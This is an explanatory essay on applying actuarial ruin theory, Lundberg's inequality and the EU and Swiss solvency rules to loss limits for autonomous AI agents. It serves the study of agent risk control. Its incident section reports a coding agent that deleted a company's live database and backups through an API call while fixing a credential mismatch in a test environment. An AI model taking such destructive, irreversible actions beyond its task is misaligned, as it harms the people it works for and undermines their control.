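# Ruin probability constraints from actuarial science for autonomous agents taking risky actions

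## Risky actions, reserves and four ways to limit loss

A ruin probability constraint caps the chance that accumulated losses will ever use up a fixed reserve. The idea comes from insurers, who collect premiums at a steady rate, pay claims that arrive at random, and hold capital in reserve for periods when claims exceed premiums. Ruin theory, which the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg founded in 1903 and which still uses his formula, is the mathematics of how likely that capital is to run out. AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent here is an AI system that acts as well as answers, for example by spending money, changing records or moving a machine, and whoever deploys it can absorb only a limited amount of damage. The open questions are whether a cap that suits an insurer also suits an agent, and how it compares with the caps that AI researchers already use.

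An agent that handles complaints for an online shop might issue refunds and correct entries in the order database. Most of its errors will be small, such as refunding a customer ten dollars too much or entering a wrong postcode that someone fixes the next morning. A few will be much worse, such as deleting a table of orders or sending a large payment to the wrong account. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, distinguishes agents from chatbots on the grounds that the software running an agent cannot reverse a refund or database change on its own once the agent has committed it.

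In one mundane kind of error, an agent sends a refund, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent sends the refund again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects results on such repetition from two benchmarks. In UndoBench, naive retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated a change to stored data that was still in progress, or that had come up a second time, in 56–74% of episodes. An idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat, cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. A shop can tolerate an occasional double refund because it can ask for the money back.

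Judging whether an action can be undone is harder than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime, so an email to a customer can't be undone once it arrives. Restoring the earlier state can also do damage. For example, deleting a table that the agent created may also delete a row that someone else has since added, even though the database then looks exactly as it did before the agent started.

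Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes by recoverability. Of the 203 tools above the lowest class, 115 were in the highest, least recoverable class. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were less recoverable. Any errors in the draft labels therefore probably make the tools look more recoverable than they are.

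Agents usually take less risky actions than their tools allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, of which 0.8% appeared irreversible. This figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls takes about eight irreversible steps. Most of these will be harmless, since even an email can't be unsent but usually does no damage. Anthropic sampled calls individually and could not link them into sessions, so nobody can tell from the data whether the irreversible steps are spread across many runs or concentrated in a few.

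A single call can cause a serious loss. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that the agent had been working in a test environment, hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours. Railway, which hosted the data, later restored it.

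The same deletion would have been only a nuisance if the agent had used Railway's dashboard, where a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours. The agent instead used the API, the interface for other programs, where deletion was immediate and could not be undone. Abdelwahab reports in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. Whether deleting a volume is reversible therefore depends on the route used and on what copies exist elsewhere.

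### How small risks add up

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A run is one sequence of actions from start to finish, and the horizon is the period, or the number of actions, that the risk calculation covers.

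The reserve is the amount of loss that the agent's owner can absorb. Ruin happens when cumulative net losses exhaust the reserve, after which the agent or the firm cannot continue, or nobody can undo the harm. For refunds the reserve is money, but for the database it is less clear. It could be the number of hours the shop can stay offline, or the number of orders its staff could reconstruct from old emails. An action that destroys something irreplaceable counts as a single loss larger than the whole reserve.

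Now suppose that each action carries a 0.1% chance of a serious failure, and that a failure at one action tells nothing about the others. An action goes well with probability 0.999. For 1,000 actions in a row to go well, that number has to be multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which gives about 0.37. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% over 100 actions and over 99% over 5,000. In general, for n independent actions that each fail with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep it under 1% across 1,000 actions, an owner needs a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per action, a hundred times lower than 0.1%.

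The same arithmetic applies across runs. If an agent has a 1% chance of disaster per run and its owner runs it 100 times a year, the chance of at least one disaster in the year is 63%. A risk figure means very little without a horizon, and it is easy to quote a limit per action or per run even though the firm that could be ruined has to survive all of them.

### Four limits

The usual constraint in safe reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward, with safety conditions added) is a cap on the average. Write C for the total cost of a run, the sum of whatever costs its actions incur. An expected-cost limit is

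E[C] ≤ d,

where E is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce and d is the threshold. Kushwaha and colleagues treat this as the standard form, often with a discount that makes later costs count for less. It is convenient, and for wear, fuel or small overpayments it is probably what one wants. But an agent that loses 100 dollars in every run has the same expected cost as an agent that loses nothing in 999 runs and 100,000 dollars in the thousandth. A firm with 50,000 dollars in the bank can afford only one of them.

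A chance constraint is a cap on the probability that a run ever leaves a set of safe states. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who trained a humanoid robot and a small drone, give it in this form:

P(the state is safe at every step from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here T is the horizon and δ is the failure probability that the designer will accept, for instance the chance that the drone hits something at any point in its flight. Mestres and colleagues point out that a limit on expected cost can imply a chance constraint if the cost is well chosen, but that the two are not equivalent. Suppose the cost is one unit for each unsafe step. The average number of unsafe steps is always at least as large as the chance of having any, so keeping the average at or below δ keeps the chance there too. But keeping the chance at or below δ does not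 guarantee the same for the average. A robot that leaves the safe set in one run out of 100, and then stays outside for 200 steps, has a 1% failure probability but an average of two unsafe steps per run.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by applying the cost only once, on entry to a failure state. The expected cost is then "essentially" the probability of failure, a qualification they make because of discounting. Either way, a chance constraint depends only on whether a run left the safe set, so a scratch and a crash count the same if both lie outside it.

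CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is about how bad the bad cases are. It builds on VaR, value at risk, which is the loss that a run exceeds only with a stated small probability. CVaR is the average loss in the worst cases, those at or beyond the VaR. For a total loss L with a smooth distribution, the limit is

E[L | L ≥ VaR(L)] ≤ b.

Suppose the shop looks back at 100 runs of its agent. In 95 of them the agent lost less than 200 dollars, and in the other five it lost 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 40,000. The CVaR for the worst 5% is the average of those five losses, 10,000 dollars. If the largest loss had been four million instead, the VaR would not have changed, but the CVaR would have risen to 802,000. The meaning of α varies between papers. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) uses it for a confidence level, such as 95%, while Kushwaha and colleagues use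 it for the worst fraction, such as 5%.

The ruin probability brings in the reserve. Let u be the reserve at the start and R(t) what remains after t actions, that is, u minus all losses so far plus any gains. A ruin limit is

P(R(t) ≤ 0 for some t ≤ T) ≤ ε,

the probability that the reserve hits zero at some time up to the horizon, capped at a small number ε. Actuaries vary the details. In *Insurance risk models in a heterogeneous time-dependent population* (2026) ruin means that a surplus starting from u becomes negative, so a firm with exactly nothing left is still alive. *Hybrid Risk Processes* (2025) takes the same line and sets no end date, which it calls the classical definition of insolvency: the time of ruin is the first moment the surplus falls below zero, and is infinite if that never happens.

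An agent's owner usually cares about a finite number of actions. The closest actuarial models move in discrete steps, like the one in *Finite-Time Ruin for the Compound Markov Binomial Risk Model* (2025). In that model, the firm earns one unit per period, and if it starts with nothing, any claim in the first period ruins it.

The words "for some t" in the formula make ruin depend on the path as well as the final result. Suppose the shop's agent also buys stock from an account that holds 10,000 dollars. It spends 6,000, then 5,000, and then sells everything for 20,000. On paper the run ends with a profit of 9,000 dollars, but the account stood at minus 1,000 after the second purchase, so the agent was ruined before the sale. If the sale had come first, the account would never have fallen below zero, and the final result would have been the same. A limit on the average or the CVaR of the final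 result therefore cannot distinguish the two runs. If ruin stops the agent, the sale in the first run never takes place, so a simulation that continues past zero will show a profit that the agent could not have made.

A chance constraint can also do this if the designer includes the account balance in the state and counts every balance above zero as safe. In that sense a ruin limit is a kind of chance constraint, and Kushwaha and colleagues list bankruptcy among their examples of failure probabilities. The actuarial version adds a running record of the balance. Small losses that are each harmless draw on the same reserve, so the risk of the next action depends on how much the earlier ones have left.

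### Losses that arrive together

The 63% figure assumed independence. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Only then can we multiply their probabilities to get the probability that both happen. Correlation is the tendency of two quantities to be high together or low together. It often arises from a common cause, which is a shared condition that makes many losses likely at once.

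Home insurance has both kinds of loss. An insurer might have 1,000 houses on its books, each with a 0.1% chance of a claim in a given year, and a reserve that ten claims would exhaust, ignoring premiums. If the claims are for kitchen fires in different towns, they are close to independent. The insurer then averages one claim a year, and the chance of ten or more in a year is about one in nine million. If all the houses are beside one river and the claims come from a flood that reaches every house or none, the average is still one claim a year, but the chance of exhausting the reserve rises to one in 1,000, roughly nine thousand times as high.

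A common cause of claims can raise or lower the risk of ruin, depending on the size of the reserve. The chance of at least one claim is 63% for the fires and only 0.1% for the flood, so an insurer that a single claim would ruin should prefer to cover the flood, while an insurer that can absorb nine claims should prefer the fires. The risk to a single house is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a common cause.

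Unmodelled dependence is the problem that arises when the link exists but the calculation leaves it out, usually because someone assumed independence for convenience. For agents, that assumption is doubtful even within one run. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how uncertainty about the right action at one step carries forward into later steps, and how an early irreversible action limits the corrections still available. If the shop's agent has misread the refund policy, it will misread it for the next customer as well.

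The PocketOS failure also had a common cause. The API call that deleted the volume cascaded to the backups, which, by Abdelwahab's account, then looked unavailable to the customer. The chance that both would appear lost in this way was the chance of that one call. A firm that multiplied the chance of losing its database by the chance of losing its backup would underestimate this risk, because the multiplication assumes that the two losses are independent.

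## An insurer with a reserve: Lundberg's model and its translation to an agent

Filip Lundberg introduced the basic model of ruin in his 1903 doctoral thesis. He wrote mostly in Swedish and ran insurance companies for a living, and other actuaries paid the work little attention for nearly thirty years. In the 1930s the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér republished the model on a firmer mathematical footing, and it is now named after both men.

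In the Cramér-Lundberg model, an insurer starts with a reserve u, collects premiums at a constant rate c and pays claims as they arrive. At time t it has

U(t) = u + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N),

where N is the number of claims so far and X₁, X₂ and so on are their sizes. (Actuaries write U(t) for what remains of the reserve because they need the letter R for something else.) Claims arrive as a Poisson process. This means that in any short stretch of time h the chance of a claim is about λh, regardless of what happened before, and two claims never arrive at the same instant. Claim sizes are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ. The insurer therefore pays out λμ per unit of time on average.

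The premium rate c has to exceed λμ, the expected claims per unit of time. If c is below λμ, the reserve drifts down and eventually runs out. If c equals λμ, the reserve still swings so widely over time that ruin is certain, whatever u is. Lemvig (2023) calls c > λμ the net profit condition in *Stochastic Processes in Non-Life Insurance (SkadeStok)*, lecture notes from Copenhagen. Actuaries often write the premium as c = (1 + θ)λμ, where θ is the loading, the margin on top of expected claims, as in *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019).

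The model is simple enough to solve, but it is crude. Lemvig points out that it has a fixed number of customers and no seasonal variation, and that a profitable insurer's reserve grows forever because it pays no dividends.

### Lundberg's inequality

Write ψ(u) for the probability that an insurer with starting reserve u is ever ruined. Lundberg's inequality is

ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru).

The number R is the adjustment coefficient, the positive solution of

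λ(E[e^(RX)] − 1) = cR,

where X is the size of one claim. Both sides are zero at R = 0. The right side is a straight line with slope c. The left side starts with slope λμ and then curves upwards, because the exponential gives more and more weight to large claims. Under the net profit condition the line is steeper at the start, so the curve begins below it and crosses it once, further along. That crossing is R. A higher premium moves it to the right, and larger or more variable claims move it to the left.

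The proof follows e^(−RU(t)) instead of the reserve itself. This quantity is close to zero when the insurer has plenty of money, equals 1 when the reserve is exactly zero, and exceeds 1 at ruin. Over a period of length t, premiums multiply it by e^(−Rct), and each claim X multiplies it by e^(RX). With Poisson arrivals, all the claims together multiply it on average by e^(λt(E[e^(RX)] − 1)). The average combined factor is therefore

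e^(t[λ(E[e^(RX)] − 1) − cR]),

and the definition of R makes the square bracket zero, so the factor is 1. Whatever has happened so far, the expected future value of e^(−RU(t)) equals its present value. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

A gambler can't turn a fair game into a favourable one by choosing when to leave, as long as the choice uses no knowledge of the future and there is a last round. So suppose the insurer stops at ruin or at a fixed time t, whichever comes first. The average of e^(−RU) at that moment must still be its starting value, e^(−Ru). In the cases where ruin came first, the value is above 1. In all other cases it is at least positive. The average is therefore at least as large as the probability of ruin by time t, which gives

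P(ruin by time t) ≤ e^(−Ru).

The right-hand side does not contain t, so the bound is the same for a week, a century or for ever.

The inequality is not exact because the claim that causes ruin usually takes the insurer's reserve below zero, by an amount called the overshoot. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* derives the inequality in another way and also drops the overshoot term. *Ruin theory incorporating MIPP-type jumps* (2026) applies the martingale method to a newer model of claim arrivals and gets a bound of the same form.

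### A worked example

Suppose one claim arrives per unit of time on average, claim sizes have an exponential distribution with mean 1, and premiums are 20% above expected claims, so c = 1.2. For these claims E[e^(RX)] = 1/(1 − R), and the equation for R becomes

1/(1 − R) − 1 = 1.2R,

which gives R = 1/6. Exponential claims are one of the rare cases with an exact formula for ruin, which Lemvig derives. With these numbers it is

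ψ(u) = (1/1.2) e^(−u/6).

An insurer with no reserve has an 83% chance of ruin. With a reserve of u = 20 the chance is 3.0%, and at u = 40 it is 0.11%. Lundberg's inequality gives upper bounds of 3.6% and 0.13% for these two reserves, which are close to these values.

Doubling the reserve from 20 to 40 cuts the risk of ruin by a factor of 28, because an insurer with claims like these has to lose its reserve piece by piece. Its reserve must first fall from 40 to below 20, which has a 3.0% chance. The insurer is then in roughly the same position as one that starts with 20, and has another 3.0% chance of ruin. Multiplying the two gives 0.09%. The true figure is a little higher because the claim that takes the reserve past 20 usually leaves it somewhat lower than 20. Every extra 13.8 units of reserve, about fourteen average claims, make ruin ten times less likely.

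The loading matters as much as the reserve. Cutting it from 20% to 10% lowers R to 1/11 and raises the ruin probability at u = 20 from 3.0% to 15%.

### Heavy tails and claims that come together

R exists only if E[e^(RX)] is finite for some positive R, which requires the chance of a very large claim to shrink at least exponentially with its size. For heavy-tailed claims, this average is infinite for every positive R, so the equation has no solution and there is no Lundberg inequality. Heavy-tailed claims are common in insurance. For example, *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) mentions the lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed, as a model for car claims.

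If the chance that a claim exceeds x is 1/(1 + x)², the mean claim is still 1 and premiums 20% above expected claims. But about one claim in 441 exceeds 20, compared with one in 485 million under the exponential distribution.

A rough argument gives the ruin probability. The reserve grows by 0.2 per unit of time on average, so at time t it is about u + 0.2t. The chance that a claim at that time exceeds the whole reserve is 1/(1 + u + 0.2t)². Adding this up over all t gives

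ψ(u) ≈ 5/(1 + u).

A theorem in Lemvig's notes confirms this for large reserves u, but it is inaccurate for small ones. With a reserve of 1,000, the insurer has about a 0.5% chance of ruin, and doubling the reserve only halves that. With exponential claims, a reserve of 31 would give the same 0.5% chance, and doubling it would reduce the risk to 0.003%.

The piece-by-piece argument fails for heavy-tailed claims because one claim can use up both halves of the reserve at once. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* calls this the principle of a single big jump. The account can therefore look healthy until a single claim empties it. Ruin from exponential claims usually follows a run of bad periods, so an owner watching the balance may have time to raise premiums or stop.

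Small claims can have the same effect if they arrive together. Klinge and Schmeck (2026), in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, replace the calendar in the ordinary model with a random clock that sometimes jumps forward. All the claims from the skipped period then land at once, as when a hailstorm damages many cars. The clock matches calendar time on average, so expected claims and the premium that covers them do not change. They prove that if R still exists, this clustering always lowers it. In one example, individual claims are exponential with mean 1, as above, and only a tenth of the clock's movement comes from jumps. Because those jumps are heavy-tailed, the ruin probability falls more slowly than any exponential. With a suitable choice of jumps, it can fall as slowly as one likes.

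The effect is large even without heavy tails. Suppose the claims in the worked example arrive in batches of ten, on average once every ten units of time. Average claims and the premium stay the same, but R drops from 0.167 to 0.032. The ruin probability rises from 3.0% to about 46% at u = 20, and from 0.11% to about 25% at u = 40. To get back to 3.0%, the insurer would need a reserve of about 106. An actuary who checked only the number of claims per year and their sizes, and assumed independence, would still think a reserve of 20 was enough.

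### From an insurer to an agent

Chen explicitly draws an analogy between insurance and AI agents, in which a reserve runs down as the agent is allowed to act. The analogy translates into Lundberg's notation as follows.

| Symbol | For an insurer | For the owner of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| u | capital at the start | the loss that the owner can absorb |
| c | premiums per unit of time | value that the agent earns per action |
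| λ | claims per unit of time | harmful side effects per action |
| X | the size of one claim | the cost of one harmful side effect |
| c > λμ | premiums exceed expected claims | the agent earns more than it costs in damage |
| ψ(u) | the chance of insolvency | the chance that damage ever exhausts the reserve |

An agent acts in steps, so it is easier to work with the net gain from each action. *On the adjustment coefficient, drawdowns and Lundberg-type bounds for random walk* (Meilijson, 2008) defines the adjustment coefficient of a single gamble with net gain X as the positive α for which E[e^(−αX)] = 1. Its inverse, 1/α, is an index of riskiness that the economists Aumann and Serrano proposed.

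Suppose an online shop's agent earns one dollar for each complaint it settles, but once in 1,000 complaints makes an error that costs 500 dollars. On average it makes about 50 cents per complaint. The equation is

0.999e^(−α) + 0.001e^(500α) = 1,

which gives α ≈ 0.0025 and a riskiness of about 400 dollars. If errors are independent, the chance that the agent ever exhausts a reserve of u dollars is at most e^(−u/400), so a reserve of about 1,840 dollars keeps it under 1%. This is a useful answer to get from three numbers, but it depends on several conditions that an insurer can often meet and an agent may not.

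Unlike the number of house fires, which does not depend on the insurer's reserve, an agent's losses depend on its actions, and its policy may react to the reserve. For instance, it may take bigger risks after a loss to win the money back. *Lundberg-type inequalities for non-homogeneous risk models* (Zhou, Sakhanenko and Guo, 2020) extends the martingale proof to claims whose distribution changes over time, but this extension is not enough for an agent that chooses its own risks.

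One way is to fix a value of R and allow only actions for which E[e^(−RX)] ≤ 1. Then e^(−RU) never rises on average, whichever permitted action the agent picks, and the rest of Lundberg's proof still holds. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) uses this kind of condition for betting. The plain Kelly rule is to stake the share of wealth that maximises long-run growth, which is 20% for a coin that pays even money and wins 60% of the time. A gambler betting on the same coin who also wants less than a 10% chance of ever falling below half the starting wealth must stake at most about 9% to satisfy the condition.

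The rule has two drawbacks for agents. First, it blocks every action that could cause a loss and has no gain of its own, such as sending a customer a legally required notice, unless someone assigns the action a value. Second, the average has to hold given everything that has happened so far. As in the batch problem, an agent that has misread the refund policy has a higher chance of error on the next complaint than one in 1,000, so a test that still uses that figure will allow actions it should block.

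**Harm that money cannot offset.** Lundberg's formula adds premiums to and subtracts claims from the same account. An agent that has earned 50,000 dollars could therefore destroy customer data worth 50,000 dollars and end with the reserve it started with. This may be acceptable to an owner who regards both as money, but it isn't acceptable to the customers, and such offsetting makes little sense for medical records or injuries.

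The owner could keep a separate reserve for such harm and add nothing to it. But then c = 0, the net profit condition fails, and ruin is certain in the long run if harmful events keep arriving. The owner can therefore limit the probability of ruin only over a finite horizon. If a single harmful event is enough for ruin, a 0.1% chance of one per action gives a 63% chance of ruin over 1,000 actions.

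Some harm is reversible if someone acts in time. Klinge and Schmeck mention recent work on "Parisian" ruin, which happens only if the reserve stays below zero for long enough. This definition would suit a shop that can survive a day offline but not a month.

An agent that is paid only when it finishes a job has running costs but no steady income. Its situation is closer to the dual risk model than to Lundberg's, because in the dual model expenses are constant and gains arrive at random. *On dual risk models with proportional gains and dependencies* (2024) gives start-ups and the Polish games company CD Projekt as examples. With constant expenses and no sudden losses, the reserve shrinks gradually and the owner can see ruin coming. An agent that also makes costly errors faces the risk of sudden losses as well.

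The owner may also withdraw the profits. Lundberg's infinite-horizon bound relies on the reserve growing over time, but an agent whose account returns to the same level every month faces the same risk of ruin every month.

**Unknown losses.** All these formulas assume that λ and the distribution of X are known. In the worked example, if the insurer expects one claim per unit of time but the true rate is 1.1, its chance of ruin at u = 20 is 17% instead of 3.0%. At a rate of 1.2, ruin is certain whatever the reserve, so the overall ruin probability can't be lower than the probability that the true rate is at least 1.2.

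The size of the losses is even harder to learn. With the heavy-tailed claims above, 100 recorded losses have an 80% chance of including none more than 20 times the average. A new agent may have no record, and has to learn its odds while it draws down the reserve. An insurer with decades of claims on similar houses can estimate its odds much better, although it can still be wrong about the tail.

### A ruin limit on a government's budget

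Yokomatsu and Pflug (2026), in *Optimal risk reduction and insurance for government infrastructure protection*, apply a ruin limit to a decision outside the insurance business, where the policy does change the claims. A government must pay for rebuilding after disasters. Its reserve is the gap between its current debt and the most it can borrow. It maximizes its expected budget for other purposes while keeping the chance of ever exhausting the reserve at or below 8%.

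The government can spend money on defences such as levees, which absorb the first part of the damage in every disaster. It can also buy insurance that pays for damage above a chosen threshold. Defences make costly disasters rarer and insurance caps the cost of each one, but both reduce the income available to rebuild the reserve.

Yokomatsu and Pflug take their numbers from Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, and fill the gaps with assumptions, so the case is hypothetical. Disasters arrive 0.57 times a year and cost an average of 5.75% of GDP each, while the reserve is only 2.66% of GDP. Without defences or insurance, the exact formula for exponential claims gives about a 75% chance of ruin. The best policy they find is to build defences that absorb damage up to 6% of GDP and to insure any remaining loss above 3% of GDP. Disasters then cause damage only about once in five years.

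The ruin limit is the only reason to buy the insurance, which costs 50% more than its expected payout. On these figures, the government would pay about 1.03% of GDP a year and get back 0.69% on average. Yokomatsu and Pflug prove that a government that maximises its expected budget without a binding ruin limit would never buy it. The equivalent for an agent might be making backups or requesting a human check even when doing so uses more resources than it saves on average.

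Yokomatsu and Pflug also report that, with a reserve of 5.32% of GDP, the chance of ruin rises from 2.4% at an insurance threshold of 3.5% to 28% at 4%, the next value on their grid. They take this as a sign of how steeply the risk rises near the limit, and advise choosing the grid with care.

But the 28% is probably a numerical error. In the Cramér-Lundberg model, the chance of ruin with no reserve equals expected losses divided by income, which gives the 83% in the worked example. With defences near 6% of GDP and a threshold of 4%, this chance is about 24%, and a larger reserve can only lower it. An error of this size matters for a ruin limit because maximising the budget pushes the policy to the limit, where a miscalculation can rule out a safe policy or allow a dangerous one.

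## Two solvency rules: the EU's 1-in-200 test and Switzerland's expected shortfall

Yokomatsu and Pflug chose 8% as the ruin limit for their hypothetical government. Insurers in Europe have no such choice, because the law fixes how much capital they must hold. The EU does this through its Solvency II Directive of 2009, and Switzerland through the Swiss Solvency Test, in force since 2011. In *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)*, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA calls the principles of the two equivalent, but the formulas measure different things.

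In an introductory paragraph of the directive, the European Union says an insurer should hold enough capital that "ruin occurs no more often than once in every 200 cases", or equivalently that it has at least a 99.5% chance of meeting its obligations over the next 12 months. Article 101 defines the required capital as the 99.5% VaR, over one year, of the insurer's own funds, which are roughly its assets minus its liabilities. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, reproduces this formula in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*.

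The Swiss ordinance on insurance supervision, the *Aufsichtsverordnung*, uses expected shortfall, also called CVaR. An insurer estimates what its capital might be in 12 months and averages the worst 1% of outcomes. It has enough capital today if that average is not negative.

The EU is revising its rules through *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), which is already in force. EIOPA (2026) announced in July that the changes will apply from 30 January 2027. The summary of the reform in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) mentions no change to the 99.5% level or the one-year period, but it describes less cautious calculations. For example, the reform cuts the risk margin, an amount that insurers add to the value of their liabilities, by about 21%. An insurer can therefore report a stronger position against the same 1-in-200 standard without changing its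 business.

### How often and how much

Suppose insurer A covers one oil rig and insurer B covers one port. The last two rows show the capital each would need under the two measures, ignoring premiums.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss in a year | 0.4% | 4% |
| Size of the loss | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss per year | $4 million | $4 million |
| 99.5% VaR | 0 | $100 million |
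| 99% expected shortfall | $400 million | $100 million |

An expected-cost limit doesn't distinguish between A and B. B is riskier by the EU's measure, while A is riskier by the Swiss measure. A has no loss in 99.6% of years, so its 99.5% VaR would be zero even if the rig could cause $10 billion of damage. The worst 1% of A's years includes the 0.4% with a $1 billion loss and another 0.6% with no loss, so its expected shortfall is $400 million.

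That $400 million doesn't make A's failure any less likely, though. The loss of the rig, which has a 0.4% probability, would still ruin it, but would leave $600 million unpaid instead of $1,000 million.

The Swiss measure can also be more lenient. An insurer with a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million has an expected shortfall of $90 million. If it holds $90 million in capital, it fails in 0.9% of years, nearly twice as often as the EU's standard allows. Each failure leaves it only $10 million short, however. Capital equal to the 99% expected shortfall always keeps the chance of failure below 1%.

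Most insurers have many policies and a smoother range of losses, so the two measures usually give closer results. If annual losses follow a normal distribution, the 99.5% VaR is 2.58 standard deviations above the mean and the 99% expected shortfall is 2.67. The gap is wider for heavy tails. If the chance that the year's loss exceeds x is 1/(1 + x)², as for the heavy-tailed claims in Lundberg's model above, the VaR is 13 times the average loss and the expected shortfall is 19 times. But about half of this expected shortfall comes from losses that occur less than once in 400 years. No insurer has records that long, so the extra protection depends on a guess about the shape of the tail.

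### A check at the end of the year

Both formulas compare the insurer's capital today with its capital in a year, so they don't detect ruin during the year if the capital recovers by the end of it.

Suppose an insurer's capital moves up and down in many small steps, with both directions equally likely, and has a 0.5% chance of being below zero at the end of the year. Once the capital hits zero, it is as likely to finish the year above zero as below. So for every path that ends below zero, another touches zero and recovers. The chance of hitting zero at some point in the year is therefore about 1%, twice the chance of ending below it.

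This gap disappears if the reserve can only shrink, because an insurer that runs out of money then cannot recover. The gap matters for an agent that earns money as it works, such as the one above that bought stock before selling it.

EU insurers must monitor their capital requirement continuously. An insurer that falls below a lower floor, the Minimum Capital Requirement, loses its licence unless it recovers quickly. In Switzerland, an insurer whose capital drops below 100% of the requirement has two months to submit a recovery plan. Below 33%, it must stop selling policies and wind up its business unless it can show FINMA that its recovery measures will clearly work within a short time.

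One Swiss rule would translate well to agents. An insurer needs FINMA's approval for certain actions, such as paying a dividend, that would leave it below the 100% line. An agent's owner could likewise let it spend freely as long as its reserve stays above a set level, and require approval for any payment that would take the reserve below that level. This helps against gradual losses, but much less against a single large loss that nobody chose.

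### Correlation matrices

Under the EU's standard formula, an insurer first calculates a capital charge for each type of risk separately and then combines the charges. For two risks with charges a and b, the total is

√(a² + b² + 2rab),

where r is the correlation that the law assigns to the pair. If both charges are 100 million, the total is 141 million at r = 0, 158 million at 0.25, 173 million at 0.5 and 200 million at 1. The directive's correlation matrix, the table of these values, has 0 between life and non-life insurance and 0.25 between most other pairs. It has 0.5 between non-life insurance and the default of firms that owe the insurer money, perhaps because a catastrophe can also bankrupt the reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

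The formula is exact for normally distributed losses but can be wrong for others, even if the correlation is right. Suppose two lines of business each have a 1% chance a year of losing 100 million, and a storm makes both lose in 0.6% of years. Each line has a 99.5% VaR of 100 million, and the correlation between them is about 0.6, so the formula gives a total of 179 million. But the storm costs 200 million, so an insurer holding 179 million would fail in 0.6% of years instead of the permitted 0.5%. It would need to hold the full 200 million to meet the limit.

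The correlations come from limited evidence. The new EU regulation cuts one of them, between a fall in interest rates and a rise in the extra yield that investors demand on risky bonds, from 0.5 to 0.25. The European Commission's reason is that the largest moves of the two kinds did not happen at the same time in the past. This evidence is relevant, but any historical record contains few extreme moves, and the next crisis could combine them. The regulation also corrects an older assumption that positive interest rates could not become negative, which the Commission says may have led to significant underestimates of risk.

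### Hurricane Andrew

A correlation matrix between types of risk does not account for dependence within one type. Home insurers faced such dependence when Hurricane Andrew hit South Florida on 24 August 1992. AIR Worldwide's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact* attributes $15.5 billion in insured losses and the insolvency of 11 insurers to the storm. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) counts 790,000 claims and reports that the insolvencies left nearly 25,000 claims, worth $500 million, unpaid.

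These figures imply an average claim of about $20,000, which almost any insurer could pay, but ten thousand such claims from one storm cost $200 million. Only about 3% of claims, by number and by value, went unpaid, so the industry as a whole had enough capital. The insurers that failed had too little to pay their own share of the claims.

Insurers had underestimated that share because they didn't track where the houses were or what they were worth. They estimated possible hurricane losses from the premiums they collected, as Insurance Post's *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today* explains, and premiums had grown more slowly than property values. Reinsurers usually saw only statewide totals, according to Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022), so they couldn't tell whether the houses were spread across Florida or clustered on one stretch of coast. Recent experience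 didn't help either, because no major hurricane had made landfall in the state for 17 years.

Better models already existed. AIR, which sells them, estimated within hours that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Churney and Ma (2012) of AIR recall that most of the industry did not believe the estimate. AIR has an interest in telling this story, but the actual losses were even higher than it estimated. Three months after the storm, AIR's Karen Clark (1992) wrote in *Hurricane Andrew’s Message to Insurers* that Andrew was far from the worst case and should have surprised nobody.

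A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible storms and adds up the damage each would do to the insured buildings. Because each simulated storm hits houses on the same street together, the insurer doesn't have to guess how their losses are correlated. But the addresses and values entered into the model still have to be right. If an insurer had put its premium-based estimate into the EU or Swiss formula in 1992, either would have given a low figure. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) warns that the problem persists, because many small accounts that each look reasonable can add up to a peak exposure that nobody has modelled.

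### Scenarios and stress tests

Swiss law deals with such concentrations through scenarios. FINMA prescribes some, and each insurer must add its own, including extreme events that affect several types of risk at once. If an insurer's model doesn't adequately capture a scenario, the insurer must include that scenario in its required capital. FINMA can also order separate stress tests, in which insurers calculate how a standard set of adverse events would affect them.

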